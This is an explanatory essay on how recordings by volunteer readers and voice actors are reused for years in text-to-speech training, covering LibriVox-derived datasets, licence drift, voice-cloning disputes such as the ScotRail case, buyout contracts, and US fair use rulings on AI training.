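# Consent given once, used for years: recordings in AI training and who is paid for a model's lasting value

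## How one recording comes to be used for years

Text-to-speech software turns written words into spoken audio. Developers build it by training a model on recordings of people. They run many hours of speech and matching transcripts through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output follows the patterns in the recordings. A contributor is anyone whose voice, performance or work is in the training data, such as a voice actor, an audiobook narrator, a singer or sometimes a volunteer, whether or not that person owns the recording.

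Many contributors agreed to a much narrower use of their recordings than training. For example, a narrator reads one book for one fee. The audio later goes into a dataset, the dataset into a model, and the model into products that may still be on sale ten years after the session. People disagree about what anyone then owes the narrator. Some think the original fee was enough. Others think that training never needed permission, that every new use needs new consent, or that payments should continue for as long as the model makes money.

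Much of that argument depends on who holds the file at each stage and what the speaker knew. These facts are easiest to see in LibriVox, a volunteer audiobook project whose recordings underlie a large part of speech research. LibriVox is unusual because its readers worked unpaid and deliberately gave up their copyright, so any problems found there should be worse for people who gave up less.

### From the session to the archive

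In paid work, the speaker reads a script and delivers the audio to the client, usually a publisher, game studio or agency, which keeps the master files. A contract sets the uses, media, period and users that the licence covers. In a buyout, a common arrangement, the client makes a single payment for all the agreed uses and owes nothing later. The speaker knows about the current job and whatever the contract mentions.

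LibriVox, which the Montreal writer Hugh McGuire started in August 2005, makes audiobooks without a client or a fee. Volunteers read aloud from books whose US copyright has expired, and the project dedicates each audiobook to the public domain on publication (Internet Archive, *Public Domain Spotlight*, 2025). Nobody holds copyright in a public-domain work, so nobody can use copyright to attach conditions to it.

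LibriVox's *Copyright and Public Domain*, its guidance for volunteers, warns that anyone can use the audio "however they wish", can make money from it and need not credit the reader. It lists things people have already done with the recordings, such as remixing them into music or selling them on CD through eBay, and things they might do, including playing *Origin of Species* behind a pornographic film. It tells volunteers, "You really have to let go!" The project considered a Creative Commons licence early on but decided against adding any restrictions.

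The warning is very plain, but neither list includes training a speech model or making a synthetic voice that sounds like the volunteer who made the recording. The film is probably the worst use a volunteer in 2006 would have imagined.

LibriVox explains on its wiki that once a volunteer has delivered the chapters, the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, hosts the files. Anyone can then keep a complete copy without having to tell the volunteer. Volunteers tend to find out by accident. One found a recording for sale on Amazon and asked in the forum thread *Librivox books on Amazon* whether this was legal. An administrator replied that it was. Another got the reply "Old news" in the thread *Donation taken from Librivox and sold on Apple Books!* after finding volunteers' readings on sale under invented narrators' names.

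### From the archive to the dataset

Before audiobooks can be used as training data, somebody has to cut the audio into short clips and match each clip to its words. Vassil Panayotov and colleagues did this in 2015 for LibriSpeech, which holds about 982 hours of audio from 2,484 LibriVox readers. They meant it for speech recognition, the task of turning speech into text.

Four years later a Google team wanted the same readers for the opposite task. Zen, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *LibriTTS*, explained that LibriSpeech was a poor fit for synthesis. Its sampling rate was too low, its clips broke off at pauses in the middle of sentences, its transcripts had no punctuation, and some of its audio was noisy. So the team went back to the original LibriVox files and recut them:

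1. They split each book into sentences and spelled out numbers and abbreviations.
2. They ran Google's speech recogniser over each chapter to find the matching stretch of text.
3. They aligned text and audio word by word, with an engine built for YouTube captions, and kept a sentence only if every word matched.
4. They threw out clips with too much background noise.

LibriTTS kept about 60% of the audio, or 586 hours from 2,456 speakers. The median amount of audio per volunteer reader fell from about 25 minutes to about 15.

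Zen and colleagues then trained models on the result and asked listeners to rate how natural six of the readers sounded in synthetic speech and in real recordings. The paper identifies these readers only by number. Reader 19's synthetic speech scored 4.39 out of 5, against 4.57 for the real recordings. Reader 5717's scored 3.72, against 4.46. By 2019, a model could already imitate an unpaid volunteer passably. A synthetic voice made to sound like one identifiable person is called a voice clone, or a digital replica in contracts and statutes. It is debatable whether "reader 19" counts as identifiable, although the recordings are public. The paper closes by thanking the thousands of volunteers as a group.

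Linda Johnson is one volunteer who was credited by name. *The LJ Speech Dataset* (Ito and Johnson, 2017) contains 13,100 clips of her reading from seven non-fiction books, just under 24 hours in all, recorded in 2016 and 2017. Because she is the only speaker, a model trained on this dataset alone sounds much like her, and researchers have often used it for that purpose. The suggested citation lists Johnson as a co-author, but the terms do not require anyone to use it. The only other request is to use the data "for good and not evil".

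The datasets then got much bigger. Libri-Light, from 2020, collects about 60,000 hours of LibriVox audio without transcripts. Libriheavy adds transcripts to 50,000 hours of that audio, according to *FC-TTS* (2026), a paper on controlling the style of synthetic speech. *FC-TTS* used all 50,000 hours for training. At this stage the dataset's makers hold their own copies of the clips and publish them under a licence they choose. The public-domain terms didn't require them to tell readers that their recordings were being used, and a reader who doesn't follow speech research would have no reason to know.

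### From the dataset to a product, and to the next model

Many current systems are foundation voice models, which are general speech models trained on very many speakers and not meant to sound like any one of them. *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. The team, led from the game company KRAFTON, gathered 615,000 hours of English speech. Three of the sources are sets of audiobook readings originally from LibriVox: Libriheavy (42,000 hours after the team dropped long clips), HiFiTTS2 (37,000) and a cleaned-up LibriTTS (552). Together they make up about 13% of the speech gathered, though the same reading may well appear more than once.

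The team then filtered out the worst clips, checking for noise, silence and transcripts that didn't match the audio. The audiobook sets, read carefully into decent microphones, lost few clips. The cleaned-up LibriTTS kept 97.7% and the other two kept over 94%, while a noisier part of another corpus, People's Speech, kept 48%.

The volunteers' recordings contributed to the finished system in a second way. The last component of the pipeline, the vocoder, turns the model's output into a sound wave, and the team used an existing one trained on LibriTTS. The largest Raon model can imitate a stranger's voice from a short sample. Part of that ability comes from recordings of people who read Victorian novels aloud for fun, though the speech it produces need not sound like any of them.

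Later work keeps reusing the same recordings. *PhonoVoxtLM* (October 2026) describes a model that both transcribes and generates speech, trained on data that include Libri-Light, LibriSpeech and LibriTTS. The LibriSpeech readings were at least eleven years old by then.

After training, the developer has the model's parameters. Kim and colleagues published theirs, so anybody can download them, but commercial firms more often keep them private and sell access. The company that makes the product deals with the customers and collects the revenue. The speaker receives nothing new at this point, and nobody is obliged to notify them.

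Developers also build successor models from existing products by training an earlier model further, training on its output or reusing its data. *Antalia-2 Mini* (2026) presents a small Turkish text-to-speech model trained entirely on synthetic speech. Its makers offer it as a download, an Android engine and an online service, but have not released the training data or the scripts that generated it. The system that produced the synthetic speech was presumably trained on recordings of real people, but outsiders have no way to trace the speech back to them.

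Developers also reuse components of one model in another. *EMILIA2* (2026) presents a very large speech dataset and two models trained on it. Both models started from the parameters of an existing language model, and one also uses the component of CosyVoice 3 that converts sound into discrete units. CosyVoice 3 is an earlier speech model whose training recordings are not public.

### Four rights in one audio file

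An audiobook recording can have more than one owner, because the file has at least four layers of rights and different people can hold them.

| Layer | What it covers | Who usually holds it | At LibriVox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The words of the book | Author, translator or publisher | Expired in the US |
| Sound recording | The fixed audio | Whoever paid for the session | Given to the public domain |
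| Performance | The act of reading | The narrator, until a contract transfers it | Released along with the audio |
| Voice | The speaker's identity | The speaker | Not covered by the copyright guidance |

The layers are legally separate. LibriVox will accept a reading of Kafka's *Die Verwandlung* in the original German, because its US copyright has expired, but will refuse a reading of David Wyllie's 2002 English translation, which is still protected. Protection for the performance varies by country. Many legal systems give performers their own right, while US law mostly covers performances through the copyright in the sound recording.

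Unlike the other rights in a recording, rights in a voice don't come from copyright. In much of the United States they come under the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of audio datasets, cites *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, the 1988 case in which Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler. The agency had a licence for the song, but the court held that Midler could still sue over the use of her voice. Agnew and colleagues add that a recorded voice is also a biometric identifier, because it yields a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify the speaker.

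An AI company that wants to train on a publisher's audiobook catalogue needs a licence for both the text and the sound recordings. When the publisher controls both, as it often does, it signs the licence and receives the fee. An author may have a royalty clause that gives them a share. A narrator on a buyout, who was paid once with nothing further due, gets none of the fee unless the contract or a union agreement provides otherwise.

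The narrator still holds the rights to their voice, but how much those rights are worth depends on the product. A company that wants to clone one narrator has good reason to ask that narrator for permission. But if a company uses recordings of 10,000 narrators to train a foundation voice model that sounds like none of them, it can argue that it is using nobody's identity and that the publisher's signature is enough.

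The same gap exists at LibriVox, where readers receive no fee. In the forum thread *Plato's Socrates, Librivox readers and AI*, a developer said he had used five readers' voices in a free AI project and hoped they would approve. Another person asked whether releasing a work into the public domain also gives up "likeness rights" in a voice, for any purpose, forever. That person hoped not, and called the area legally untested.

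Readers disagree about the reuse of their recordings. In *Synthetic voices from Librivox recordings*, one volunteer distinguished understanding the public domain intellectually from "being faced with the practical implications of it". Another, Andy Minter, compared reading for LibriVox to playing sport in public and was delighted that someone might turn "an honest penny" from it. Some professionals are less comfortable. A press release from the Belgian company VoiceProductions, carried by The Auto Channel (2025), argued that "public domain does not mean public ownership" and that nobody had mentioned AI when the speakers gave their recordings. This argument is shaky on copyright, since public domain means more or less that nobody can object, but it may have some merit when applied to the voice layer.

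### Why one permission lasts so long

A recording can be used for years partly because of its licence terms. A public-domain dedication has no end date, the common open licences last as long as the copyright, and a buyout often has no time limit. People using a recording under these terms don't have to ask for permission again, as an advertising client does when a one-year licence expires.

The second reason is technical. Training changes the parameters, and the parameters stay changed. A developer can delete every audio file the day after training ends and the product will work just as well. A radio station that loses its right to a song has to stop playing it, but a speech model never needs to play the recording again. (Lawyers disagree about whether the parameters amount to a copy of the recording.)

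Reusing the data also costs almost nothing. The whole of LJ Speech is a 2.6-gigabyte download, and any number of people can use it without depleting it. Computing is expensive, since Kim and colleagues needed about 9,000 hours of processor time to train their larger model, but the readings were free. Researchers therefore have no budgetary reason to stop using LibriVox, and it remains common in research. Agnew and colleagues found LibriVox or something derived from it in 35 of the 59 speech papers they examined, all of them posted between May 2023 and May 2024.

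These reasons reinforce one another. Even if a reader persuaded the Internet Archive to take a recording down, the clips would remain in LibriSpeech and every copy of it, and models trained on them would work as before.

### What happens to the licence on the way

Each time somebody repackages a dataset, they have to state a licence for it. LibriVox put no conditions on its audio, but LibriSpeech and LibriTTS, which contain that audio, carry CC BY 4.0, a licence that requires credit. The credit goes to the makers of the dataset, who issued the licence, because the readers had waived theirs. *FC-TTS* lists Libriheavy under Apache 2.0, a software licence, while Kim and colleagues list it as "Public Domain".

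This is harmless for LibriVox recordings, which had no conditions to lose. But Kim and colleagues also list GigaSpeech, a 10,000-hour corpus, under Apache 2.0. Agnew and colleagues traced its audio to YouTube videos and podcasts. Many of the podcasts are under terms that do not permit commercial use, which a developer would not learn from the Apache 2.0 label alone.

Two audits indicate how common this is. In one, Agnew and colleagues identified 175 datasets in recent research papers on audio AI, and two of the researchers independently checked each dataset's origins.

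| Type of dataset | Number | Scraped from the web | Likely to infringe copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 80 | 24% | 20% |
| Music | 61 | 36% | 33% |
| Other sounds | 31 | 32% | 35% |
| Music and speech | 3 | 0% | 0% |

They call the infringement figures conservative. They also examined nine large or popular datasets more closely. Six had licences that could limit training or commercial use. The other three were LibriVox, Mozilla's Common Voice and VCTK, whose speakers all read aloud for a recording project.

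The second, wider audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced 3,916 public datasets back to their sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories and older papers. Only 95 of these were speech datasets, but they held 775,000 hours. The team, part of a volunteer group, the Data Provenance Initiative, compared the licence on each dataset with the terms attached to the material inside it. Of the speech datasets, 33% had a non-commercial licence, but 78% of the speech hours came with a non-commercial restriction from at least one source.

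| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content whose dataset licence conflicts with its source's terms | 79% of tokens | 55% of hours | 65% of hours |
| Datasets with no licence documented | 19% | 14% | 36% |

Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure text. Longpre and colleagues blame repackaging, in which one team after another issues a new licence without passing on the old documentation.

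Part of the mismatch behind the 55% figure is between datasets and YouTube's terms, and the speakers might not object. YouTube supplies 69% of the speech in the audit, and its terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site even when the person who uploaded a video has chosen an open licence. Conversely, a dataset that complies with every licence may contain people who never heard of it, because a licence records what the owner allowed, and the owner is often not the speaker. Neither audit measures how many speakers agreed to training.

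Both audits also cover mostly public data. Of the 77 proprietary datasets that Agnew and colleagues found, 61 had never been released. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers should evaluate synthetic speech, complain that technical reports often describe their training data only as "in-house data". This is true of some of the strongest speech models. Kim and colleagues put the training data of one, Qwen3-TTS, at around five million hours, roughly eight times their own pool.

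Some dataset builders have started to distinguish between kinds of permission. The *EMILIA2* team collected 229,000 hours of audio in 41 languages from podcasts, livestreams, interviews and similar sources. Their ethics statement separates three permissions that a single licence label combines: permission to process the audio, to train a model on it, and to publish or redistribute the results. A podcast might be cleared for processing but not for publication or redistribution. The statement adds that public access alone does not count as consent or as a right to redistribute.

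The team therefore plans to publish links, annotations and code, and to leave the source audio where it is. If someone asks for a recording to be removed, the team will take it off the list and keep it out of later versions.

That is an improvement on a bare "Apache 2.0", but the statement gives no count of how many recordings passed each test and describes no step in which anyone asked the speakers. A later version of the list can't change a model that somebody trained from an earlier one, and the team has already trained its own two models.

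## The view that one payment settles the matter

Buyers of recordings often hold that a signed contract and a paid fee end the matter. On this view, a narrator who sold a recording outright is like someone who sold a house before prices tripled. The seller may regret the deal, but the buyer owes nothing more. The argument applies only to people who were asked and paid, so a developer who scraped podcasts cannot use it. Where there is a contract, the argument is a serious one, and some working voice actors agree with it.

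### Why buyers want to pay once

The simplest argument is freedom of contract, the principle that adults may sell what is theirs on whatever terms they accept. Voices, an online marketplace for hiring voice actors, made this case to actors in its webinar *For the Record*, where the host, Juliana Jones, told them, "You decide before you record, not after." She said the company's sales staff try to steer clients from perpetual licences towards fixed terms, but that the client makes the final choice. Some actors are content with perpetual terms, and Voices does not want to "take away those job opportunities". A ban on perpetual licences would protect actors who dislike them, but would also take away work that other actors had chosen.

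Buyers also point out that a fee is certain. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* calls acting "an industry of feast and famine", and a performer with rent due may reasonably prefer money now to a percentage of something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a start-up pays 200 actors $2,000 each to record training data. It has spent $400,000 before it has a product. If the product fails, the actors keep their fees, whereas a revenue share would have paid them nothing. On this view, the buyer should keep any gain because it took the risk of loss.

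The fees can be large. Victoria Lynn Carol, an actor on the Voices panel, began with AI jobs worth $1,000 or $2,000. She now asks for at least about $25,000 if a client wants to clone her voice, use it in perpetuity or stop her working for competitors. Jones described a cloning job with a one-year exclusivity clause that drew bids of $80,000 to $110,000, because the fee had to replace a year of other work. These are success stories from a recruiting event, where anyone who applied for an AI job afterwards entered a draw for a $300 gift card. Of those who registered, 58% had never applied for an AI job on the site and another 21% had applied and heard nothing back. But the fees show that some actors notice broad terms and charge for them.

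The buyer also wants clean title, which means that nobody outside the deal has a claim on what it bought. Customers, investors and potential acquirers will want to know that a former contributor can't shut the product down. Voices now sells this assurance. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Voices launches AI customer service voice platform* that the company launched a range of voices for automated customer service in June 2026, as business buyers were asking harder questions about where synthetic voices come from. The same month, Voices (2026) advertised "fully licensed" character voices to game studios and model builders.

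Undisputed rights to a recording matter more when it is used to train a model than when it is used in an advert. A broadcaster can withdraw one advert and continue operating, but a developer cannot easily remove one speaker from a model's parameters. If each of 10,000 contributors could cancel at will, any one of them could threaten the whole product, and the last to agree could demand the most.

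Some products also need a voice for longer than a person can supply it. In Sayer Hamilton's *I Think I'm A Clone Now*, a voice artist describes working out a cloning arrangement with a British rail operator. She writes that they had to solve the problem of death. A railway presumably goes on opening stations and changing routes after its announcer has died.

The last argument is about the cost of administering yearly payments. If a developer set aside $100,000 a year for 10,000 narrators, each would be due $10. Finding each narrator, checking their identity, dealing with tax in several countries and working out whose recordings mattered could easily cost more than that. A single payment at the recording session avoids these costs.

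This argument applies well to foundation voice models but poorly to voice clones, because a clone comes from one known person and the software already counts what it generates. The Logic reports that actors on Voices.com set their own rates and earn money when their clone generates audio, and the marketplace takes a cut. Even for training datasets, a marketplace that has just paid an actor has the details it needs to pay them again, though deciding how much each person's recording was worth is still expensive.

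### What a perpetual grant permits

Entertainment contracts have long used a stock formula in which the performer gives the client a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, sublicensable" right to use the recording in "all media now known or later devised". This lets a studio release an old film on videotape, and later on disc, without tracking down the cast, but an AI developer can do much more with the same right.

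| Phrase | Ordinary meaning | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual | The permission has no end date | Train a new model in 2036 on a 2026 recording without asking again |
| Irrevocable | The performer can't cancel by changing their mind | Build on the recording without planning for its removal |
| Worldwide | The permission has no territorial limit | Train in one country and sell in all the others |
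| Sublicensable | The client can extend the permission to others | Supply the recording, or a voice made from it, to customers and other AI companies |
| All media now known or later devised | The permission covers formats that did not exist at signing | Argue that synthetic speech is one of them |

"Perpetual" is the word that worries actors most, but other words in the contract may matter more. As Jones told the Voices audience, "perpetual use is not the same as unlimited use". The client still has to keep to the medium, territory and purpose in the contract. A perpetual licence to train a speech recogniser would let the developer train speech recognisers forever, but not sell a clone of the speaker's voice.

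Jeffrey Armour, another of the panellists, had recorded almost twenty hours of training data for two companies in six months. He said that he accepts that many dataset jobs are perpetual, but he checks that the company will use the recordings only internally and will not clone him. He also expects the company not to sell them to anyone else. A contract that combines all five phrases in the table with the words "for any purpose" gives the performer none of these protections.

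The ban on resale also affects future work. Michael Kaplan, the third panellist, expects steady demand for dataset recordings because new companies will keep appearing and have to hire actors to build their own datasets. That holds only if older companies can't pass theirs on. Under sublicensable grants, a new company could license an existing dataset instead of hiring actors.

A performer who gives "irrevocable" consent cannot cancel it under the contract, but can still sue a client who goes beyond the agreed uses, and privacy law in some countries may allow the performer to withdraw consent anyway.

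The phrase about future media is the least certain of the five when applied to AI. Videotape and streaming deliver a performance to an audience, while training uses the performance to build a model that can produce new ones. It is debatable whether that counts as a "medium". A cautious developer would want the contract to name training and synthetic voices explicitly.

### Three disputed voices

The British voice actor Greg Marston once recorded a session for IBM. Tech Newsday's *AI voice cloning threatens livelihoods of voice actors, others*, which draws on *The New York Times*, dates the session to 2003, though 2005 is also cited. Marston gave IBM permission to use the recording and assumed it would be used only to play back the words he had read. Many years later he found a synthetic version of his voice, named "Connor", on the website of the Wimbledon tennis tournament. IBM had been selling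 the voice to websites, which could use it to speak any text.

Tech Newsday doesn't report a fee, a reply from IBM or a settlement. Marston still works. In a June 2026 column for RadioToday, *Views from the studio… Artificial voices in a human world*, he wrote that he opposes AI only when it replaces people and their jobs. He added that radio stations are starting to generate the idents and branding he used to record. He doesn't mention IBM in the column.

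Remie Michelle Clarke told Voquent, a voice-over agency, that she learned about the clone of her voice when a sound engineer she had worked with for over 17 years rang to ask how she had started working with AI voice sites such as Revoicer.com. She had never worked with Revoicer. One of its developers told *The Washington Post*, in a story carried by the Press Herald, that a licence from Microsoft gave the company unrestricted access to her voice sample. Presumably Clarke had at some point given Microsoft rights broad enough to license her voice to others.

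Within hours of the Press Herald's call, Revoicer promised to take the voice down but maintained that it was not responsible for Clarke's situation. According to the newspaper, Clarke could charge $2,000 for a thirty-second recording, while a realistic clone cost $27 a month, so her fee for one recording would pay for about six years of the clone.

The best-documented dispute is over train announcements in Scotland. Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that sells text-to-speech software. BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* reports that she believed the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning software. In May 2025 the publicly owned train operator ScotRail introduced an automated announcer called Iona, which ReadSpeaker had built using her voice. Potter called it a "dreadful" robotic version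 of herself and said she had already spent years trying to get her data removed.

ReadSpeaker said a "very clear contract" allowed it to use synthesised voices for businesses and organisations, according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*. But Sky News had seen correspondence in which the company appeared to reassure Potter's agents that it "would never sell" the recordings to anyone else.

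Both statements could be literally true. ReadSpeaker may have kept the audio files and sold only the speech that its software produced from them. The difference would be obvious to an engineer, but an agent asking whether a client's voice would be sold probably wouldn't see it, and most likely took the assurance to cover both.

ScotRail at first told Potter that the matter was between her and ReadSpeaker. On 5 June 2025 Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, said that ScotRail was working to put it right (Bussey, 2025, *Company forced to fix AI train announcer*). *Scotrail to replace controversial AI announcer* (Villegas, 2025) reported that the operator was set to replace Iona by late August. In December ScotRail launched a new synthetic announcer based on the voice of an employee, Vannessa Sloan (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). It made the new voice with ReadSpeaker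 too, called the system "ethically produced" in a statement carried by Rail Technology Magazine, and planned to extend it to more trains during 2026.

Potter got Iona replaced, but the coverage records no further payment to her and no ruling on her contract. ReadSpeaker kept ScotRail as a customer. ScotRail was arguably the loser, since it had bought a voice that came with a signed contract and needed a new one within seven months. A buyout is supposed to spare the buyer this kind of trouble. It failed here because Potter and ReadSpeaker had different ideas of what she had sold, and ScotRail, as a public body, could not comfortably keep using the voice on the basis of ReadSpeaker's interpretation.

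### How often actors receive such offers

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US non-profit, runs the most relevant survey. *The State of Voiceover* (2026) collected 1,379 responses between 22 January and 22 February 2026. NAVA recruited respondents through social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list of around 4,000. Actors worried about AI were probably more likely to answer, so the results are better evidence of what happens in the trade than of how often it happens.

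NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026) reports that 21% of the voice actors surveyed said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, six percentage points more than in 2025. Others may have lost work without knowing it, because a client who switches to a synthetic voice doesn't have to tell the actor who would otherwise have got the job.

Evidence on one-time fees is thinner. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026), a news article about NAVA's lobbying in Washington, says that nearly a third of voice actors have been asked to license their voice for AI, "often for a one-time fee". NAVA's own list of AI questions covers whether respondents had agreed to let someone make a synthetic version of their voice, what it was for and roughly how much it earned in 2025, but not whether the money came as a single payment. The claim about one-time fees is plausible,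 given how common buyouts are in the trade, but the listed questions give no basis for quoting "often" as a survey result.

The respondents' comments, as NAVA summarizes them, are less hostile to AI than its campaigning might suggest. Some respondents expect good pay for the use of a synthetic voice, and others say they might reconsider their opposition later. The terms matter a great deal to people like these.

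### Pricing a use that nobody foresaw

The main objection to a buyout is that a seller can't put a price on a use they have never heard of. If a car company wants Carol to voice no other cars for a year, she can price that exclusivity by adding up the work she would have to turn down. Marston couldn't make a similar calculation in the early 2000s, because he thought he was selling playback of the words he had read.

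Buyers reply that they could not foresee it either. Commercial text-to-speech at the time mostly joined short snippets of recorded speech, and the neural networks behind current voice clones were more than a decade away. If speech synthesis had failed to advance, Marston would have kept his fee even though the recordings were useless to IBM. On this account, both sides are warned by a contract's mention of media "later devised" that new technology may appear, and the fee includes whatever the performer wanted for taking that chance.

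The reply is fair but incomplete, because equal ignorance did not leave the two sides with equal risks. A broad grant works like an option, in that the buyer can wait to see which new uses turn out to be profitable and take up only those. The seller gains nothing from these uses and can lose work if one competes with live recording, as Clarke's clone did at $27 a month. A sensible person might still sell such an option for a high enough fee, but nothing in the reported cases suggests that anyone charged for it, and Marston evidently didn't know he was selling one.

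Potter's case fits the objection less well. She was recording for a text-to-speech company in 2021, so the technology itself can hardly have surprised her, though the kind of customer did. The threat to jobs was also fairly well known by then. The NZ Herald reported that in a 2022 survey by Equity, the British performers' union, 93% of audio artists said AI threatened employment, compared with 65% of members overall. Her better argument is that the company's reassurances to her agents conflicted with how broad its contract was, and that argument would apply equally to a technology everyone understood.

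Since about 2023, it has become harder for either side to claim ignorance. In February of that year, WBUR (2023) reported that a growing number of voice actors were being asked to sign over AI rights to their voices. Hollywood's actors went on strike that summer, and according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, one cause was a proposal to let studios use AI replicas of background actors in perpetuity in return for a single day's pay. The actors objected because they understood the offer.

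Many newer agreements explicitly cover AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the US actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, announced a deal with the voice company Replica Studios in January 2024 that lets performers opt out of perpetual use. Replica's chief executive said that it licensed voices for a period of time, so at least one buyer thought it could build a business without owning them forever. Time limits are easier to apply to a voice clone, because a company can switch it off. NAVA's *fAIr Voices* publishes the terms of another company, Ethovox, which limit each AI voice to the use the performer agreed to and give the performer continuing control.

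The freedom-of-contract argument is strong for someone who reads a 2026 contract that says "training", asks for a price and gets it, because that person has not been tricked. It is strongest for established actors like Carol, who often turns down exclusive deals. It is weaker for a newcomer considering a dataset job with perpetual use already written into the brief, who can usually only accept or refuse the terms. A defender of buyouts would rightly say that most jobs work this way, but a newcomer's fee is then less likely to include anything extra for perpetuity.

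Naming AI in the contract doesn't fully solve the problem of unforeseen uses. A clause that permits training may not mention successor models, the use of the first model's synthetic speech to train a second, or a sale of the company. Armour is comfortable because his recordings stay inside the company that hired him, but if a larger firm bought that company, it would normally get the dataset too. A contract could name each of these possibilities and price them separately, but few people will want to negotiate all that over a $1,000 job.

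## The view that training needs no permission

Some AI developers and copyright scholars argue that learning from a lawfully obtained recording is not a use that anyone has to license. This claim is broader than the buyout argument, which depends on a contract. A trainee narrator can buy an audiobook, study how the reader handles dialogue and pauses, and build a career on what they learn without paying the reader anything more. On this view, a developer that trains a speech model on the same audiobook is doing much the same thing. If it owed nothing for the training, it can hardly owe anything for the tenth year of sales or for a successor model.

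Copyright law supports part of this view. It protects particular expression, such as the words of a book or the sounds on a recording, but not a method or a style. Nobody owns the way English speakers stress a question, which is the kind of pattern a speech model learns from thousands of readers. US law is especially permissive about imitating sound recordings. The owner can stop others from copying the actual sounds, but not from making new sounds that resemble them.

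But a developer has to copy the files to train on them, usually many times, and copyright restricts copying. In the United States, the argument therefore depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission or payment.

### Fair use applied to recordings

Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors listed in the Copyright Act, and whoever did the copying has to prove the defence.

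| Factor | What a judge asks | Training a speech model on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Does the copying serve a new purpose, and is it commercial? | Helps the maker of a speech recogniser; less clear for a seller of synthetic narration |
| Nature of the work | Is the work creative, and is it already published? | Helps the copyright owner, but judges rarely give this much weight |
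| Amount used | Did the copier take more than the purpose required? | Developers copy whole recordings, but customers never hear them |
| Effect on the market | Would widespread copying of this kind reduce demand for the work? | Disputed |

Lawyers call a use "transformative" if it gives the work a new purpose or character. A speech recogniser is an easy case, because it isn't a substitute for an audiobook. Text-to-speech software is harder to classify. A general model may read out emails and bus timetables, but if a developer also sells it to publishers as a replacement for narrators, its purpose is close to that of the recordings it was trained on.

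In 2025, a Delaware judge rejected Ross Intelligence's claim that fair use allowed it to train a tool for finding court opinions on material from Thomson Reuters, its competitor. Ross took the case to a federal appeals court that April. Its tool did not generate new text, so the case is only a rough guide to speech synthesis, but it suggests that fair use is harder to claim when a product does the same job as the original.

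### Two judges, two days apart

The two main rulings on generative AI came from the same federal court in June 2025, and both concerned books and language models, not recordings. Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the firm Skadden, compare the rulings in *Fair Use and AI Training* and note that both judges found the training highly transformative. But the judges disagreed sharply about harm to the market.

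In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, which contractors cut up and scanned. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on both sets of copies in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

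The authors had compared training a model to teaching a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid such training. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. People may have to pay to get hold of a book, he wrote, but making them pay each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing "would be unthinkable". He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. He still found the training fair, because Anthropic's software stopped copied passages from reaching users and the authors did not allege otherwise.

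This is about the best support a court has given to the idea that nothing is due later. Anthropic had released seven more versions of Claude after the first and was earning more than $1 billion a year from the service, but Alsup did not require a payment for any version. The authors would also have earned nothing from the second-hand copies, since US law lets the owner of a book resell it without paying the author.

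Alsup treated building a permanent library from the pirated copies as a separate use that was not fair, and sent that part of the case to trial.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a suit by thirteen authors against Meta. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, found that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights, and turned to pirate libraries instead. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but used much of his opinion to argue that training without permission will usually be illegal.

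He considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

1. **The model might reproduce the book.** Neither side's expert could get more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books out of Meta's Llama models.
2. **The author might lose licence fees for training.** Chhabria called this circular, because a copyright owner in any fair use case could say that the copier should have paid for the use in dispute.
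3. **The model might flood the market with competing works.** This is market dilution. Chhabria thought it would often win the case for authors, even when none of the new works copied theirs.

Alsup had dismissed the third kind of harm, writing that the authors' complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce more competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that one person could use to generate countless competing works. Under Alsup's approach, copyright is supposed to allow competition from works that copy nothing, whereas Chhabria considered whether people would still have a reason to write.

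Chhabria has the stronger argument on scale. A trainee narrator who learns from an audiobook can record perhaps a few dozen books a year and needs to earn a living, while a speech model can narrate thousands at once. But scale alone doesn't prove that copying a particular set of recordings caused the harm, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they offered no real evidence on that point.

### How dilution would work for voices

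Chhabria expected dilution to vary by type of work. People who want a novel by Agatha Christie won't settle for an imitation, but people who want to know about gardening may not care who wrote the book. Recordings probably vary in a similar way, with a synthetic voice being a closer substitute for the narrator of a workplace safety course than for a celebrity reading their own memoir.

He also said that the right comparison is between a model trained on copyrighted works and one trained without them. This gives speech developers a decent argument. If a model trained only on copyright-free recordings, such as LibriVox's, would replace just as many narrators, then using copyrighted recordings did little additional harm. But a developer who makes this argument has to explain why it copied the copyrighted recordings.

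A narrator on a buyout may lose most of their work to a synthetic voice and have no copyright claim. The publisher usually owns the recording, so the right to sue over it belongs to the publisher. The fourth factor also concerns the market for the copyrighted work, here the audiobook, and not the narrator's chances of getting the next job.

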